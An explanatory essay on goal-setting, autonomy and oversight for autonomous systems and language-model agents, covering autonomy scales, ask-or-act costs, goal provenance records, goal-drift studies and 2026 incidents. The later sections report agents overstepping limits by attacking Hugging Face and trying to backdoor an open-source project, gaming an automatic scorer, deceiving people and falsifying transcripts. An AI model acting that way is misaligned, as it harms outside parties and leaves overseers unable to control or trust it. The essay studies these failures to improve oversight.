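*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes PACT, a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5 widely used in aerospace. At level 4a, the system chooses an action but performs it only if a person approves. At level 4b, it performs the action unless the person disapproves, so it proceeds if nobody responds. The underwater vehicle could use level 4b for a retreat, where delay is dangerous, and level 4a for inspecting a passing vessel.

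Level 4b works only if the operator is paying attention. An operator who has left the control room would approve every retreat without knowing it. The vehicle could prompt the operator to confirm their presence from time to time and change its rules if no confirmation arrives.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives criteria for judging whether a language-model agent has gone beyond its task. Taking a high-consequence action without confirmation while the user is present and responsive counts against the agent, as does widening the task without ever telling the user. The agent may propose a wider task without carrying it out, and it may make assumptions about details that no reasonable user would care about. By the same standard, the underwater vehicle needn't ask before turning a few metres early at the end of a survey line.

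### When an answer takes time

As agents become more autonomous, users have fewer chances to correct them before their actions take effect. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), control then tends to shift towards setting limits beforehand or stopping the agent after it has started to misbehave. An agent that asks a question gives the operator another chance to correct it, although asking also has drawbacks.

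Suppose the designers have permitted the underwater vehicle to go home if its sonar fails. Its images have become blurred, and it isn't sure whether this counts as a failure. The vehicle has a 10% chance of being wrong if it goes home, a wrong goal costs 50, and surfacing to ask costs 3. These numbers are invented. If the operator always answers and the answer is always right, the expected costs are:

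$$\text{act} = 0.10 \times 50 = 5 \qquad \text{ask} = 3$$

The vehicle should ask. The break-even chance of error is $3/50 = 6\%$, and below that it should go home without asking. Asking is less attractive when the operator may not answer. If the operator answers only 60% of the time and the vehicle otherwise goes home, the expected loss from asking is $3 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5$, which is no better than going home immediately.

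The rule fails if the vehicle misjudges its own chance of error:

| Vehicle's estimate | True chance of error | What it does | Average cost | Average cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Asks | 3 | 5 |
| 4% | 20% | Acts | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 2% | Asks | 3 | 1 |

Overconfidence has a higher cost than underconfidence here and is harder to correct. If a vehicle asks too often, the answers show that its estimate is too high, but as with T-ARTUE, asking questions can't correct a mistake the vehicle is confident about. Designers could make it ask about a random tenth of its confident decisions, which would add an average of 0.3 to the cost of each confident decision.

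The designers could also base the estimate on trials instead of the vehicle's own judgement. They would need 49 correct decisions in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 6%, by the same calculation used for the vehicle's trials. The 25 simulated trials are too few, even for the retreats they covered. If the penalty for a wrong goal were 500, the break-even chance would be 0.6%, and the designers would need 498 correct decisions in a row. For mistakes that serious, it's better to require the vehicle to ask, whatever the estimate.

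The vehicle should choose its default before it surfaces and tell the operator what that default is. If the operator's original goal is still safe to pursue, continuing with it is usually the best default. Otherwise, the vehicle should switch to a prepared contingency behaviour.

### When nobody can answer

Some language-model agents already have rules for when the user is away. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its own tasks, but its policy allowed only inspection, reporting, making tools and reversible local maintenance. It could not publish, make payments or make destructive changes to the system. The agent thus had more freedom than usual to choose goals but less to act on them. This seems a sensible trade-off, although one demonstration by the system's developers doesn't show how often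 it would work.

The underwater vehicle could similarly measure currents or test its sonar while out of contact. But it can undo fewer of its actions, since it can't recover used battery power or hide again from a crew that has seen it. Its designers would therefore have to limit the power it uses on its own goals and keep it away from other vessels.

The operator's instructions also become less reliable with time. After two weeks out of contact, the vehicle might still be surveying an area that the navy no longer needs, or that a friendly fleet has since entered. Designers can set a date after which the vehicle may only return home or try to make contact. A later date lets the vehicle complete more useful missions but also leaves it following old orders for longer.

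### Keeping a record of where goals came from

When contact resumes, the operator needs to know which goals the vehicle has pursued and who or what chose them. Goal provenance is a record of where each goal came from and why it changed. The goal lifecycle already keeps information about each goal, but Aha's examples of it don't include the goal's origin or who authorised it, so designers would have to add these. Part of an invented record might look like this:

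| Time | Goal | Source | Reason | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Survey the region | Operator | Start of mission | Operator's order |
| 11:20 | Retreat to the safe point | Retreat rule | Pings; hostile vessel assumed | Permitted goals |
| 12:05 | Survey the region | Goal manager | Pings stopped | Operator's order |
| 15:40 | Survey all but the last line | Goal manager | Battery lower than expected | None |

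The last entry shows that the vehicle weakened the operator's goal without permission. A separate program could check the record during the mission and reject any goal without a valid authority. The vehicle would then have to keep the original survey goal or ask permission to change it.

A record is useful only if it is accurate. The agent shouldn't be able to edit old entries, and the program that writes them should take each goal's source and authority from the events themselves. This is especially important for a language-model agent, which might pick up a goal from a user, a web page or another agent and then give a different reason for pursuing it.

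### Letting the system judge whether to continue

A vehicle may also drift outside the conditions in which somebody approved it for use. Fisher and colleagues propose self-certification, in which the system assesses whether it is still within those conditions and takes action if it isn't. It doesn't approve itself for new ones. It relies on four models:

- a safety model, with the limits and assumptions from the original approval;
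- a self model, describing what each component should do and how well it is working;
- a task model, with the system's goals and schedules;
- an interaction model, setting out what the system must tell people.

For example, the self model might record that a sensor should send 20 readings a second. If the sensor sends only 10, the agent can infer a fault and rely on other sensors. A fault is harder to detect when the sensor sends wrong readings at the right rate.

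Fisher and colleagues work through the case of an unmanned aircraft with a damaged antenna. The aircraft must always send its flight status to its user within the next second:

$$G\,F_{\leq 1}\,\text{send}(\text{status}, \text{user})$$

The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. When the antenna fails, a monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and alerts the agent. This inference may be wrong, since an antenna that has failed only at receiving can still send, so the agent assesses the failure further. If the aircraft can still send, it meets the requirement. Otherwise, the agent looks for another way to continue safely or makes an emergency landing.

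An aircraft that can transmit but not receive can't get a stop command. If the agent can choose its own goals, the interaction model should also require a working receiver. Otherwise, self-certification could let the aircraft continue after its operator has lost control.

The underwater vehicle can check some of the conditions in its assurance case by keeping time and estimating the current, but it can't tell from under water whether the recovery boat has gone for repairs. The operator could confirm the boat's status at each contact, and the vehicle's permission to continue could expire if no confirmation arrived.

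In Fisher and colleagues' architecture, the agent controls all four models. Keeping the safety model outside a goal-reasoning agent's control would be safer, because an agent whose goal is to finish its survey has an incentive to overrate its own condition. The architecture is also only a proposal, with no test results. Engineers would at first have to write the monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents.

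### How well language models keep to a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. It is hard to detect during a task because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A check at the end may detect the drift only after the agent has done a lot of work.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal but never ordered it to change. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal, with and without this pressure. The drift score was the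 difference, so if the pressure reduced the share from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable interpretation of an incomplete instruction, since few real fund managers should ignore every concern except profit.

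Another of their tests resembles the underwater vehicle's retreat and return. The agent first pursued profits as a temporary goal, then had to recognise when to go back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. They often made new investments correctly but didn't sell the polluting companies they had bought earlier. An operator who checked only an agent's new decisions would miss this failure to sell.

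Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift, so length alone doesn't explain it. Drift rose when they put more examples of the agent's nonsense replies in the record, which suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

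Newer models drifted much less in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A team that hands a long task from one agent to another should therefore give the new agent the operator's original goal and check the work it inherits.

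Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through by editing the agent's original instructions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers didn't announce the change in a new message, so a clear announcement might work better. Operators could also ask the agent to state its current goal. In Arike and colleagues' tests, agents' answers generally matched their measured drift, but several newer models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully.

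In a second environment, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, where critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to this goal under pressure, and most returned to it after taking over from an agent that had drifted. An agent with a low drift score in this test left dying patients waiting because they had no insurance, so resistance to drift isn't always good.

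An agent's trained values can also lead it to disobey its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three coding agents were more likely to break an instruction when it opposed values such as security and privacy. Such disobedience might sometimes protect users, but someone with access to the code could exploit it by presenting a harmful change as a security measure.

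### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can keep its assigned goal and still add others. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 261 of 695 failure cases as boundary violations, in which an agent did more than the user had asked. In one case, a project rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an attack on the person who had rejected it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies this problem in harmless tasks that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives results from about 7,500 runs. Claude Code's measured rate of unrequested actions was 0.0% when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do and 17.1% when they didn't. Stating the limits is therefore an easy and useful precaution, but the result also suggests that the agent relied on the statement instead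 of working out the limits from the task. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had a substantially lower rate than products that give agents more freedom, though the products may differ in other ways.

Agents may behave differently when they can't finish a task within its limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) consists of tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a stated limit. The completion rate is only a lower bound on the rate of violations, because an agent that doesn't complete a task may still have tried to break the limit. Testers therefore have to examine the agent's actions as well.

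### The Hugging Face incident

Tasks that seemed impossible contributed to the most serious incident of 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that many agents believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution.

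Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for the research organisation METR, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt's own summary (2026) explains that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as part of the agents' research into the scoring system. The agents had moved from solving a problem to deceiving the scorer, and then to attacking another company. Each new goal served the one before, but OpenAI had authorised only the first.

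The test was also at fault. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security adviser who blames roughly 200 impossible tasks for triggering the incident. OpenAI's isolation also failed. The impossible tasks help explain why the agents looked for another route, and the failed isolation helps explain how they could take it. Neither explains why they chose to attack an outside company when they could have reported that the tasks were impossible. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unofficial explainer, three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

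Goal provenance would have been useful here. Shivam reports that one agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the agents' message board while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that originated with it. A reliable record of sources would have shown that these goals came from another agent and not from OpenAI. But TechCentral.ie reports that the agents found ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, so such a record would need to be kept somewhere they couldn't reach.

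The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze the messages because they didn't have time to read so many themselves. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. The report's broad account of the attack is therefore more reliable than its detailed claims about what the agents were thinking.

### The UK tests and the withheld model

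Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived people who questioned it. The project's maintainer rejected the code after someone else warned that it was malicious, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

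One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions, so they aren't 19 independent failures. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the two models, because AISI's report doesn't establish that it tested them under matching conditions. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports a rate of about 21% of runs for Mythos 5, but that applies to a difficult test with safeguards switched off, not to ordinary use.

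AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists other contributing causes, including nearly impossible tasks, no live monitoring and no explicit ban on such actions. The missing ban might suggest that the agents had misunderstood their limits.

AISI's later experiments make that explanation less convincing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Clearer instructions would probably still help, but in those situations the model could already recognise the harm. The researchers found similar results in other companies'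 models.

This also makes supervision harder, because a person or program reading the model's reasoning might mistake a bad excuse for an honest error. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model appears to think everything is simulated. AISI (2026) treats the security of the test as a separate problem, and thinks that security should prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

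OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Without the tasks and instructions from the internal tests, outsiders can't tell how often it pursued a goal it knew was unauthorised and how often its limits were unclear. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for companies to log such behaviour and investigate the most serious cases for underlying motives. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out or review these investigations. An investigation of this kind could answer the question for GPT-6.1 Astra without OpenAI having to publish its tests.

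Faster intervention would reduce the damage from an incident, whatever its cause. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the tests had been running for up to three days. OpenAI plans to monitor its models' reasoning more closely and to pause some activity when staff can't quickly resolve a security alert. Pausing agents during a test does little harm, but a company whose agents run a hospital's computers would need a safe way to hand over their work first.
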